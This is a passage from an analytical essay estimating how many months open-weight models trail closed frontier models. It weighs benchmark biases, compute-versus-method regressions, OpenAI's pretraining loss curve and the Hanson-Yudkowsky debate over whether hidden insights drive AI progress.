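Raschka's December 2026 count uses a different Artificial Analysis product, the Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counts back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October, a lag of 52 days, and published the weights on 4 November, a lag of 64 days. By 3 December, when Raschka published the count, the lag had grown to 93 days, although the comparison was still between the same two models. The backward-looking lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better.

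Estimates of the lag depend on which days are counted. Suppose a follower releases a model every four months, and each one is two months behind on the day it appears. Its lag grows from two months to six before each new release and averages four. Counting only release days gives a lag of two months, while averaging over every day, as Epoch AI did for 2026, gives four. Both are correct, but the release-day figure shows the lag at its smallest.

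The choice of which of the leader's models to count from can matter even more. In a series that starts in May 2024, Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days behind, which matches the time since OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May. Measured from the release of the original GPT-4 in March 2023, the same model was about 16 months behind.

Epoch AI's October 2025 scores also point to GPT-4o as the starting model: 128.1 for Llama, 128.4 for GPT-4o and only 126.8 for the older Claude 3 Opus. This suggests that the lag is not short merely because the series begins too late to show an earlier match. Epoch AI even treated Llama as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading closed model at the time, which would make the lag zero. The 71 days measure how old Llama's level of ability was when it was released, while the 16 months measure how long Meta took to release a model at least as good as GPT-4, which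 Llama surpassed.

K3.1 Pro also allows a first check of a forecast from July 2026, when scaling01 extended the trend lines and predicted that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview's estimated ECI score of 161 about 11 months after that model was announced. The steeper trend for Moonshot alone gave 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 7 to 10.6.

K3.1 Pro outscored Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index after only six and a half months. Because scaling01 had rated Fable 5 almost equal to Mythos Preview, Moonshot seems to have beaten scaling01's forecast. The test is not quite fair, because scaling01 was predicting ECI scores, and K3 had done worse on the ECI than on Artificial Analysis's general index.

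### Errors that make the lag look too short

Tuning to public tests is probably the largest of these. A developer can train on similar tasks and keep whichever version of a model scores best. Leaders do this too, so it distorts the lag only if followers do more of it. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks the leading Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to appear close behind the best closed models, and that they can keep up on any test for which someone can build a similar training task. Lambert also considers their models strong and calls it naive to attribute their success to this focus alone.

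Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, and none tested very long documents, hacking or serious mathematics.

Self-reported scores can make the lag look shorter in the same way if only the follower's scores are self-reported. On Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of expert knowledge, every open-weight result that ended a lag measurement in the LessWrong analysis had been added by hand by the team from public or self-reported sources. On the older public tests, both leaders and followers reported many of their own scores, so some of the exaggeration should cancel out.

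Leading laboratories do not release or submit all their best models. Mythos Preview had no official ECI score, for instance. This does not always affect the backward-looking lag. scaling01 points out that leaving out Mythos made no difference for Kimi K3, which was nowhere near its level. It matters once the follower arrives. In mid-July scaling01 presumed that Anthropic had already finished training Fable 5.1. If so, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 52 days were really more than three months. (Late publication by the followers works the other way, as it did for Gopher.)

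The newest skills have the fewest tests. Lambert estimates that the field's focus shifts every 12 to 18 months, and that the leaders are now moving from programming into specialised work such as accounting, law and healthcare. He expects open-weight models to struggle there, but there is very little evidence either way. The LessWrong analysis offers a similar guess, that the lag is longer on real work than on any benchmark, because large closed laboratories have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers.

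### Errors that make the lag look too long

Open-weight models are often hosted badly. Someone with a private test does not want to send the questions to a Chinese developer's service, so they use another company that promises not to keep the data. That company may have set the model up badly, and the fault can be too slight to notice. This happens mostly with private tests, so it could explain some of the difference between results on private and public benchmarks. It cannot explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the models itself. Small details of the setup still matter, since GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics when CAISI did not use the prompt that Z.ai recommended.

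Some developers of leading closed models also have access to questions from private tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. The organisation behind ARC-AGI tests closed models through their developers' own services, so those developers receive the questions. Either kind of access could raise the closed models' scores. They would then appear to reach a given level earlier than they did, and the measured lag would be too long.

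Luck has a similar effect. A model's score varies a little from one test run to the next, and the first model to cross a threshold has often scored above its average. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models have more chances to cross early by luck.

Gaps in testing lengthen the measured lag when they affect the followers' models, as they did with Qwen3. Epoch AI's May 2026 data had no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro either, although CAISI had just called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

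Older models can be hard to rank on recent tests. yaroslavvb's longest lag is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3, which scores no higher than Claude 3 Opus on the Artificial Analysis index. But the index consists of recent, hard tests, and yaroslavvb acknowledges that models from 2023 score so low on it that their order is noisy. The same may be true of some models from 2024. In Epoch AI's October data, OpenAI's first reasoning models passed DeepSeek-V3's level 3.5 months before DeepSeek-V3 appeared.

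### The most likely lag

For the first half of 2026, six to eight months is a better estimate of the lag in general ability than two months or ten. The two-month figures come from release days and mostly public tests, which both favour the follower. The ten-month figure comes from the threshold method and from private tests, where hosting and exposure may favour the leader. The estimates with fewer of these problems lie in between: six months on the ECI without the allowance for ties, about six on scaling01's ECI trend lines, and six and eight in CAISI's two evaluations. These estimates are not fully independent, since they share several public benchmarks.

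It is harder to tell whether the lag is growing. The LessWrong analysis finds that it has grown since DeepSeek-R1. Raschka, counting days between releases, gives a lag of 130 days for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, which suggests that it has shrunk. The LessWrong analysis came out before both Kimi models, so the lag may have grown during 2025 and then shrunk. Another possibility is that the followers' catch-up has sped up more on the tests in Artificial Analysis's index than elsewhere. Scores for K3.1 Pro on private tests would help to distinguish between these explanations.

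## How much is compute, shared method or private method

The leading laboratories had far more chips than the developers of open-weight models, so a lag of six to eight months does not by itself show that the leaders had better methods. Separating the effects of compute and methods requires estimating how well each company's models would have done with the same training compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most direct attempt. It concludes that compute explains most of the performance of frontier models, and that private methods matter mainly for smaller ones. However, some of its compute figures look far too high, and if the true figures are lower, better methods, whether shared or private, could explain more of the performance.

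### A regression on 809 models

The three MIT researchers collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open-weight. For each model they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and a training compute figure from the 6 × N × D formula. They fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, and C is its training compute. The models are grouped into three release periods, and the period effect δ is the same for all models in a period, so it captures progress that the whole field shared. The company effect ν is the same for all of a developer's models and serves as the measure of private methods. The remainder, ε, is specific to each model.

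The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. A model that scores 50% has log-odds of 0. With ten times the compute, its log-odds rise to 0.79. Its odds are then e^0.79 ≈ 2.2, and its score is 2.2 / 3.2 ≈ 69%. The same increase in compute raises a score of 90% only to about 95%.

Dividing any other effect by β shows how much compute it is worth:

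M = 10^(effect / β)

Models from the last period had log-odds 0.692 higher than models from the first period with the same compute and kind of developer. Shared progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5.

Across all 809 models, differences in compute explain 32% of the variation in scores, differences between companies about 14%, and shared progress about 7%. The other 47% is specific to individual models. Mertens and colleagues summarise the company share as 14–18%, but it reaches 34% in one of their smaller samples. Compute efficiency also varies among models from the same company. After adjusting for release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency scores as well as one at the 10th percentile would with 41 times as much compute.

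The company effects are the closest thing to a measure of how much private methods contribute. The table converts them into equivalent amounts of compute, relative to small developers. The 95% ranges are based on the published standard errors and ignore uncertainty in β, so the true uncertainty is greater.

| Developer | Estimated efficiency | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 61 times | 37–99 |
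| xAI | 13 times | 0.2–950 |
| OpenAI | 10 times | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 9 times | 0.2–380 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 times | 2–22 |
| Google | 6 times | 2–19 |
| Meta | 5 times | 1–23 |
| DeepSeek | 2 times | 0.6–8 |

The study found that Microsoft's small models performed very well for their compute. It provides almost no information about OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies whose secrets matter most to this question. OpenAI might have been anywhere from a fifth as efficient as a small developer to 550 times as efficient.

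To explain progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compare the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, company effects +0.3 and model-specific effects −1.3. By their calculation, compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which they round to 80–90%. These percentages depend on the amount of compute chosen as the zero point, and a logarithmic scale has no natural zero, so the changes in log-odds are easier to interpret.

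Methods contributed more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the least compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, with company effects and shared progress contributing about equally. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which set the final record for low compute, is a cut-down version of a larger Nvidia model, retrained on that model's outputs. Its compute figure leaves out the training of the larger model, so some of the apparent efficiency of private methods comes from compute used earlier.

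### Checking the compute figures

The finding about the frontier depends on a 5,000-fold rise in compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's size, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which works out at 10^27.6 FLOP. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, implies a much lower figure. It reports that they treated each whole number in the GPT series as a hundredfold increase in compute. GPT-4.5 would then have used ten times as much as GPT-4, or 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. In that case, compute rose about 270-fold from Llama 2 70B, and its contribution falls from 2.9 to 1.9, which is still three-quarters of the improvement.

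Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the LifeArchitect.ai figures are very uncertain, and they repeat the analysis without them. Without those figures, the best model in the last period is DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2%, and compute rises 80-fold. They conclude that scale is still the main driver.

But this check has a worse problem. They put DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 18 times Epoch AI's figure of 3.3 × 10^24. They seem to have counted all 671 billion of the model's parameters instead of only the 37 billion active ones (671 / 37 ≈ 18). With Epoch AI's figure, compute rose only about fourfold from Llama 2 70B, which is worth 0.5 in log-odds out of an improvement of 1.8. Compute would explain about a quarter of the gain, and better methods most of the rest. (The published breakdown also contains an arithmetic slip. Its parts sum to 1.2 and it gives the total as 2.5, but the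 two scores imply 1.8.)

This correction is rough, because fixing the figures for every mixture-of-experts model would change β too. Fixing them would also make DeepSeek look more efficient than the table suggests.

Starting the comparison at Llama 2 70B also exaggerates the role of compute. When Meta released that model, GPT-4 was already out and had been trained with about 27 times as much compute. Because the comparison runs from a follower's model to a leader's, much of the growth it measures is the gap between Meta and OpenAI in 2023.

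The estimate of shared progress is fragile too. The period effect is 0.702 for models from the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, and 0.692 for models from the last period. Taken literally, these figures mean the field made no shared progress between the two periods, which is hard to believe. Many of the models are also fine-tuned versions of the same few base models, so the sample contains fewer than 809 independent cases.

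Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering, and this excluded the most important new method of the period. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. When Mertens and colleagues included the ten models, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

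Finally, a fixed company effect cannot capture a secret that one company has for only a few months before others catch up, which is about how long OpenAI's lead in reasoning lasted. The regression would put part of that advantage in the model-specific remainder and, once rivals had copied it, part in shared progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* describes a possible case. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on the ECI in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was getting the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year later. If so, the two companies' efficiency changed at different times, which an average over the whole period would hide.

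The study shows that models trained with similar compute can differ greatly and that some companies consistently do well with small models, but it does not show that 80–90% of frontier performance comes from compute.

### Retraining old recipes

Experiments avoid guesswork about closed models because researchers can change one part of the recipe while keeping compute fixed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) removed the improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed without each one to reach the same prediction error.

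No single improvement saved much compute. A better training algorithm or a better way of rescaling the numbers between layers cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Newer activation functions and newer ways of marking word order saved less, and the choice among common learning rate schedules made almost no difference. Together, the improvements studied had the same effect as giving 7.9 times the compute to an LSTM, a design that preceded the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of them overlap.

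Estimates from historical data are far larger than those numbers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) uses results from 230 published models and estimates the total gain from better algorithms at about 20,000-fold in nine years. It attributes a factor of seven to the transformer, which is about 20% of the total on a logarithmic scale (ln 7 / ln 20,000).

Scale may explain much of the mismatch, because some methods help little in a small run and a lot in a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design is worth a 1.1-fold increase in compute at 10^20 FLOP and a 4-fold increase at 10^25. A company that can run only small experiments might try such a method and drop it, while one with more compute would discover its value. If this is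 common, private methods and compute are hard to separate even in principle, because finding the best methods and benefiting from them both take a lot of chips.

Patel and Han ran a broader experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of them. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and newer model designs improved it 3.7-fold. The two improvements were mostly independent, so together they raised efficiency roughly 44-fold in six years.

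Developers disclose less about their data than about anything else, so gains from data could stay private. The collections in this experiment were all public, though, and followers could have had the whole 12-fold gain by downloading them.

The runs were also very small, using about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. Patel and Han think careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text. They add that model research has mostly made larger runs possible by preventing crashes and instability, and that an experiment at fixed compute cannot measure this benefit.

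### The tenfold gap in compute

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI argues that better methods are unlikely to make up for a gap of that size, because a method narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer companies more than the richer one. If all three adopt an idea that doubles efficiency, the ratio between them stays the same.

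A company with little compute has a reason to look for ways to use less of it, and DeepSeek found several. But AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so those with more of it can test more ideas, at larger scales. They can also pay more, with junior researchers earning about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI points out that scaling laws, modern language models and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google.

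Copying doesn't clearly favour poorer companies. Rich laboratories also read published papers, download open-weight models and hire academics. Epoch AI has heard, by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. If that is true, the fastest copier was another rich laboratory. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they are still paying to find out what works, even though they can draw on rivals' ideas.

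Epoch AI thinks distillation could narrow the gap several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably cannot compete fully at the frontier, though it does not rule out a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

This argument fits the measured lag better than it might seem to. If the leaders' training compute quadruples every year and nothing else changes, a company with a tenth as much is 20 months behind. But shared methods improve too. A 7.5-fold gain between the first and last periods of the Mertens study, whose midpoints are about 19 months apart, is roughly 3.5-fold a year. The leaders' effective compute then grows 4 × 3.5 = 14-fold a year, and the follower's lag is:

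ln 10 / ln 14 ≈ 0.87 years, or about ten and a half months

An actual lag of seven months would correspond to a 14^(7/12) ≈ 4.7-fold disadvantage. A follower with a tenth of the compute would have to make up the remaining factor of two, which distillation could plausibly supply. The inputs are rough, and a tenfold gap in total spending may mean a smaller gap in the final training run. Still, a lag of six to eight months is about what one would expect if the leaders had more chips and no important secrets. One would expect the same lag if the leaders had valuable secrets but the followers had equally valuable ones.

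Magic, a small company, says it has such a secret. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company's private recipe matches the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of roughly $0.5 million. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute, and it predicted text better than any open-weight base model. A fiftyfold gain would far exceed the 7.5-fold shared progress in the Mertens study and would more than cancel a tenfold gap. But training a model to predict text is only the first stage of making it useful. Magic's comparisons are also with open-weight models, so they do not show whether its recipe is better than the private ones at OpenAI or Anthropic.

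### xAI and Meta

If compute were enough by itself, every company with enough chips would keep up. xAI and Meta both had plenty, and their records diverged.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after its main rivals had started. By the ECI's trend line, its best model was 11.5 months behind the frontier in April 2025, but its new model, Grok 4, was only one month behind in July. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, which suggests that xAI made up for weaker methods with more compute. The company's founding team included researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it did not start from nothing. But whatever private methods the older laboratories had, they did not stop a well-funded newcomer from nearly catching up in about two years.

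Meta, by contrast, fell further behind despite being one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips. By the same measure, it was five months behind in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1 405B, and 19.5 months behind in February 2026. About ten of those 19.5 months passed after Llama 4's release in April 2025, so Llama 4 was nine or ten months behind when it came out.

Meta did not put its full compute into the model it released, however. Llama 4 Maverick uses 17 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 22 trillion tokens:

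6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a seventeenth of the compute behind Llama 3.1 405B. Meta was relying on a mixture-of-experts design, and on help from the much larger Behemoth, to get better performance from less compute. Meta never released Behemoth as planned and, according to Epoch AI, reportedly discussed abandoning it for a closed model. Meta then hired heavily from other laboratories for a new research group.

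Meta had the chips, and Llama 3.1 had shown that it knew how to run very large training jobs. In 2025 it may have lacked private methods that OpenAI and Google had, or it may just have made poor decisions about what to train. Its hiring spree suggests that its leaders thought it lacked the right people. Two companies are too few to measure the effect of compute, but they show that ample compute makes a fast catch-up possible without guaranteeing it.

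### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The strongest evidence against compute as the whole explanation comes from late 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss is the average error in predicting the next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it: take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then average the results. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. At 60%, the loss would be 0.51.

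OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own private code, which the models cannot have memorised from the web. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses over time in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. They left out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that the models assigned to the right token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it (e^0.156 ≈ 1.17).

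Steady growth in compute would not produce this pattern. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for Chinchilla, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss should therefore fall more slowly each year. Either OpenAI began to increase its pretraining compute much faster, or it found much better methods, or something is wrong with the measurement.

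The LessWrong forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) for an explanation that combines more compute with delayed research. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated ideas at once, and had plenty of unused compute available. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition, and the bend in METR's chart falls at about the same time.

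The list of models partly supports this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as the unusually large GPT-4.5. OpenAI had therefore already reached GPT-5.5's level in early 2025 by spending heavily on compute, and some of the 2026 improvement was a return to that level. But GPT-6.2 and an unreleased internal model went well beyond it, so the return cannot explain all of the improvement.

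Better private methods are the other main candidate. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. This may already have begun in part. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would do much to settle whether the cause is compute or method. If the new models lie on the old curve of loss against compute, OpenAI simply used more compute. If they lie well below it, OpenAI has become more efficient, though the chart would not show whether its rivals had too.

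The bend could also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss, and Mowshowitz is unsure whether the chart corrects for this. The sample of code was small. A developer that put more code in its training data would also improve more on this test than in general.

According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted on 5 December that the loss breaks from its trend, while two broader measures, the ECI and another capability index, do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A reasoning model can make up for a weaker base model by writing more before it answers, so a change in pretraining may not show up immediately in test scores.

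Pretraining also explains only part of the progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their ECI scores still rose over time, about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (52%, with a 95% interval of 35–75%). Roughly half of recent progress among open-weight models therefore came from something other than better text prediction.

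On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve, which also falls over time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Differences in tokens and training data make the two companies' loss levels hard to compare, but the timing of any bend in their curves is easier to compare. A new generation of chips or a widely known method should speed up both companies at about the same time, whereas a private method should speed up only the company that has it.

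Both companies act as if they have something to protect. Pachocki wrote that publishing the record gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Anthropic went further. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would guard even a lead of a few weeks, so this secrecy is weak evidence of how large the advantage is. But Anthropic evidently believes it knows things that its rivals don't yet know and that would speed them up.

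## What short delays show about hidden insights

Rivals now match a leading language model's general ability within about six to eight months. These short delays suggest that laboratories have not kept important methods to themselves for long. They are much weaker evidence about how many insights there are or how much each one matters, so they don't rule out that AI progress depends on hidden insights.

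### What Hanson and Yudkowsky predicted

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts the two men exchanged in 2008 and the transcript of their live debate in 2011. They argued about "foom", Yudkowsky's scenario in which a small project builds an AI that improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world within weeks. The scenario depends on how many insights are missing and how easily they spread, and both men made predictions about that, though neither forecast how far one company would trail another.

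| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many insights does progress take? | Thousands of small ones, with powerful ones rare | About ten more, of which one or two might give a decisive lead | Hanson 10, 496; Yudkowsky 445, 450 |
| Do improvements spread? | Yes, as designs converge and information leaks | Mostly not, because projects build their AIs too differently | Hanson 13, 339, 468; Yudkowsky 278–281 |
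| Where will an AI's ability come from? | Accumulated knowledge and computing power | Mainly the right architecture | Hanson 498; Yudkowsky 448 |

Yudkowsky thought researchers still lacked about ten insights as large as Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect, though he admitted that this estimate was largely intuition. He guessed that one or two such insights would put a single machine far ahead of everyone else's.

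Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do for people's work, and wanted his team to use its own tools to build better ones. The team never came close to dominating anything, and broke up after losing most of its funding. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because a useful tool also needs thousands of small improvements from the many people who build and use it.

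Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how much AI projects would share. As Yudkowsky saw the field in 2008, every project had its own design, and programmers almost never reused what another program had learned. He conceded that abstract insights would spread more easily, but noted that only a few algorithms had ever caught on widely. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible versions and then settle on a standard one, after which people can share improvements.

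### Who was right by 2023

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review posted online in 2023, judges the two men's predictions by whose followers would have been more surprised by the 15 years that followed. It puts Hanson clearly ahead on whether AI systems could share improvements. Most of the field had settled on one design, the transformer, so an improvement made for text often helped with speech and images too. People could also average the weights of two fine-tuned versions of an image generator and get a sensible blend.

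Hanson also did better on computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. But Yudkowsky was right to doubt Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson thought promising, and to expect AI before computer simulations of scanned human brains. Overall, the reviewer rates Hanson's record slightly better.

The reviewer found the number of insights harder to score, but leaned towards Hanson, citing Altman's remark about a hundred little things. Yudkowsky has argued that GPT-3 favours his side, since it has a simple architecture and can do many different things. The reviewer searched the book for a clear prediction of this kind and found none. The reviewer also noted that needing few insights does not make a design simple, since rockets are complicated even though the basic principles of steering them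 are few.

A simple architecture is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky than it looks, because much of a language model's complexity is in its training data. Hanson had expected AI to need a vast stock of human knowledge, and developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written. Google's PaLM 2 Technical Report lists 18 people for work on the data, more than for the architecture. One can fairly describe such a model as two or three insights plus a lot of compute, or as thousands of decisions about data and engineering. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson defined "insight" precisely enough to decide between these descriptions.

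### The argument from short lags

The argument against hidden insights goes roughly like this:

1. If progress came mainly from a few important insights, the laboratory that found one would keep it private.
2. A laboratory with an important private insight would stay ahead for years.
3. Rivals have usually caught up within months or a year or so.
4. Therefore, progress does not come mainly from a few important insights.

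The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is doubtful. It combines the separate claims that insights are few, that they are private, and that they matter. Hanson and Yudkowsky had both kept these claims apart. In 2008 Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. They included "lumpy design", meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices, which widens the gap, and "info leaks", which narrow it. In 2011 Yudkowsky likewise distinguished whether a much better design exists from whether only one project would have it.

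The table shows what each combination would look like from outside, assuming that the insights matter and that rivals have similar resources.

| | Methods spread quickly | Methods stay private |
|---|---|---|
| A few large insights | The leader jumps ahead and rivals follow within months | The leader jumps ahead and stays there |
| Many small insights | Companies advance together | The leader builds up a steady advantage that is hard to copy |

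A short lag is therefore evidence for the left-hand column and against the right-hand one, but it does not favour either row. Two individual ideas that mattered a great deal did not give their discoverers long leads. DeepMind's Chinchilla rule made training much more efficient, and Meta was using it within a year. The other idea was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in about four months.

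Other evidence is more useful for choosing between the rows. Researchers removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and found that no single one had even halved the compute required, which favours Hanson. The jump in mathematics scores when reasoning models arrived favours Yudkowsky. Many small gains and an occasional large one would explain both results, and Hanson had said he expected a few large insights among the small ones.

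The second premise can also be false, because a laboratory with a valuable secret may still lose its lead to a rival that has more chips or a different secret of equal value.

### How rivals catch up

Rivals may catch up quickly because the leader published its method, as Google did with the transformer, OpenAI with its scaling laws and DeepMind with the Chinchilla rule. In such cases, the delay doesn't show how long the company could have kept the method secret. Cottier tried to estimate this and guessed that another developer would have taken about six months to discover the scaling laws or match GPT-3, but the guess rests on very little data.

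Employees also take methods with them when they change jobs. In the 2011 debate, Hanson said that a software company that sets up in Silicon Valley accepts that many of its secrets will leak as employees come and go, and learns its neighbours' secrets in return. Yudkowsky called this a side effect and said he knew of no group of firms that deliberately traded discoveries among themselves while hiding them from everyone else. He said his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish theirs.

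Leaks through staff, deliberate or not, shorten the lag, but they depend on habits and rules that could change. A laboratory could tell fewer employees how its best models work, or a government could classify the research. Lags might then lengthen even though the insights were no harder to discover than before.

A leader's success may also help rivals rediscover its method by showing that the approach works, as o1 did for reasoning models. The insight may therefore have been hard to find the first time, even if rivals caught up quickly.

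An insight is no longer private once it has been published, leaked or rediscovered, but a rival whose scores have caught up through distillation may still not have learned it.

### How distillation weakens the evidence

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the leader has an important method its rivals lack. If it has one, a rival working alone has a 20% chance of catching up within six months. If it does not, the chance is 80%. The rival then catches up in time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the leader has a secret method is now:

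(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%

Now suppose the rival can also distil the leader's model, and that this gives it a separate 50% chance of catching up whether or not there is a secret. It fails only if both routes fail. Its chance of success is therefore 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% if the leader has a secret and 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% if it does not. The probability of a secret after a quick match becomes:

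(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%

A quick match is four times as likely if there was no secret method as if there was one when rivals cannot use distillation, but only 1.5 times as likely when they can. If distillation always worked, a quick match would be equally likely in both cases, so it would not be evidence of whether there was a secret.

A short delay is most informative about hidden methods when copying outputs can explain little of it, as when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement. Even that match shows only that Anthropic had no large advantage over OpenAI, since both companies could have had methods that smaller rivals lacked.

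The quick matches are not independent evidence, because they involved the same few companies, the same published research and many of the same people. Their ratios therefore can't simply be multiplied, which for four matches at 1.5 each would give a combined ratio of about five (1.5⁴).

### Secrecy as evidence

People who have worked at the leading laboratories say that the laboratories' secrets are valuable. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million amounted to a few lines of code. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that protecting the laboratories' algorithmic secrets was even more urgent than protecting model weights. Both have better information than outsiders, but Amodei also has a commercial interest in persuading people that his company has valuable secrets.

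A secret can save a company $100 million and still give it only a short lead. Suppose a few lines of code let a company do $1 billion worth of computing for $900 million. The company then gets 1.11 times as much from each unit of compute. If the leaders' training compute quadruples every year, that gain equals ln 1.11 / ln 4 ≈ 0.076 years of growth, or about four weeks. A company would need several such secrets at once to stay half a year ahead.

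The redactions in the November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research are harder to interpret. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence behind them. It found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who had seen it were unsure what it showed.

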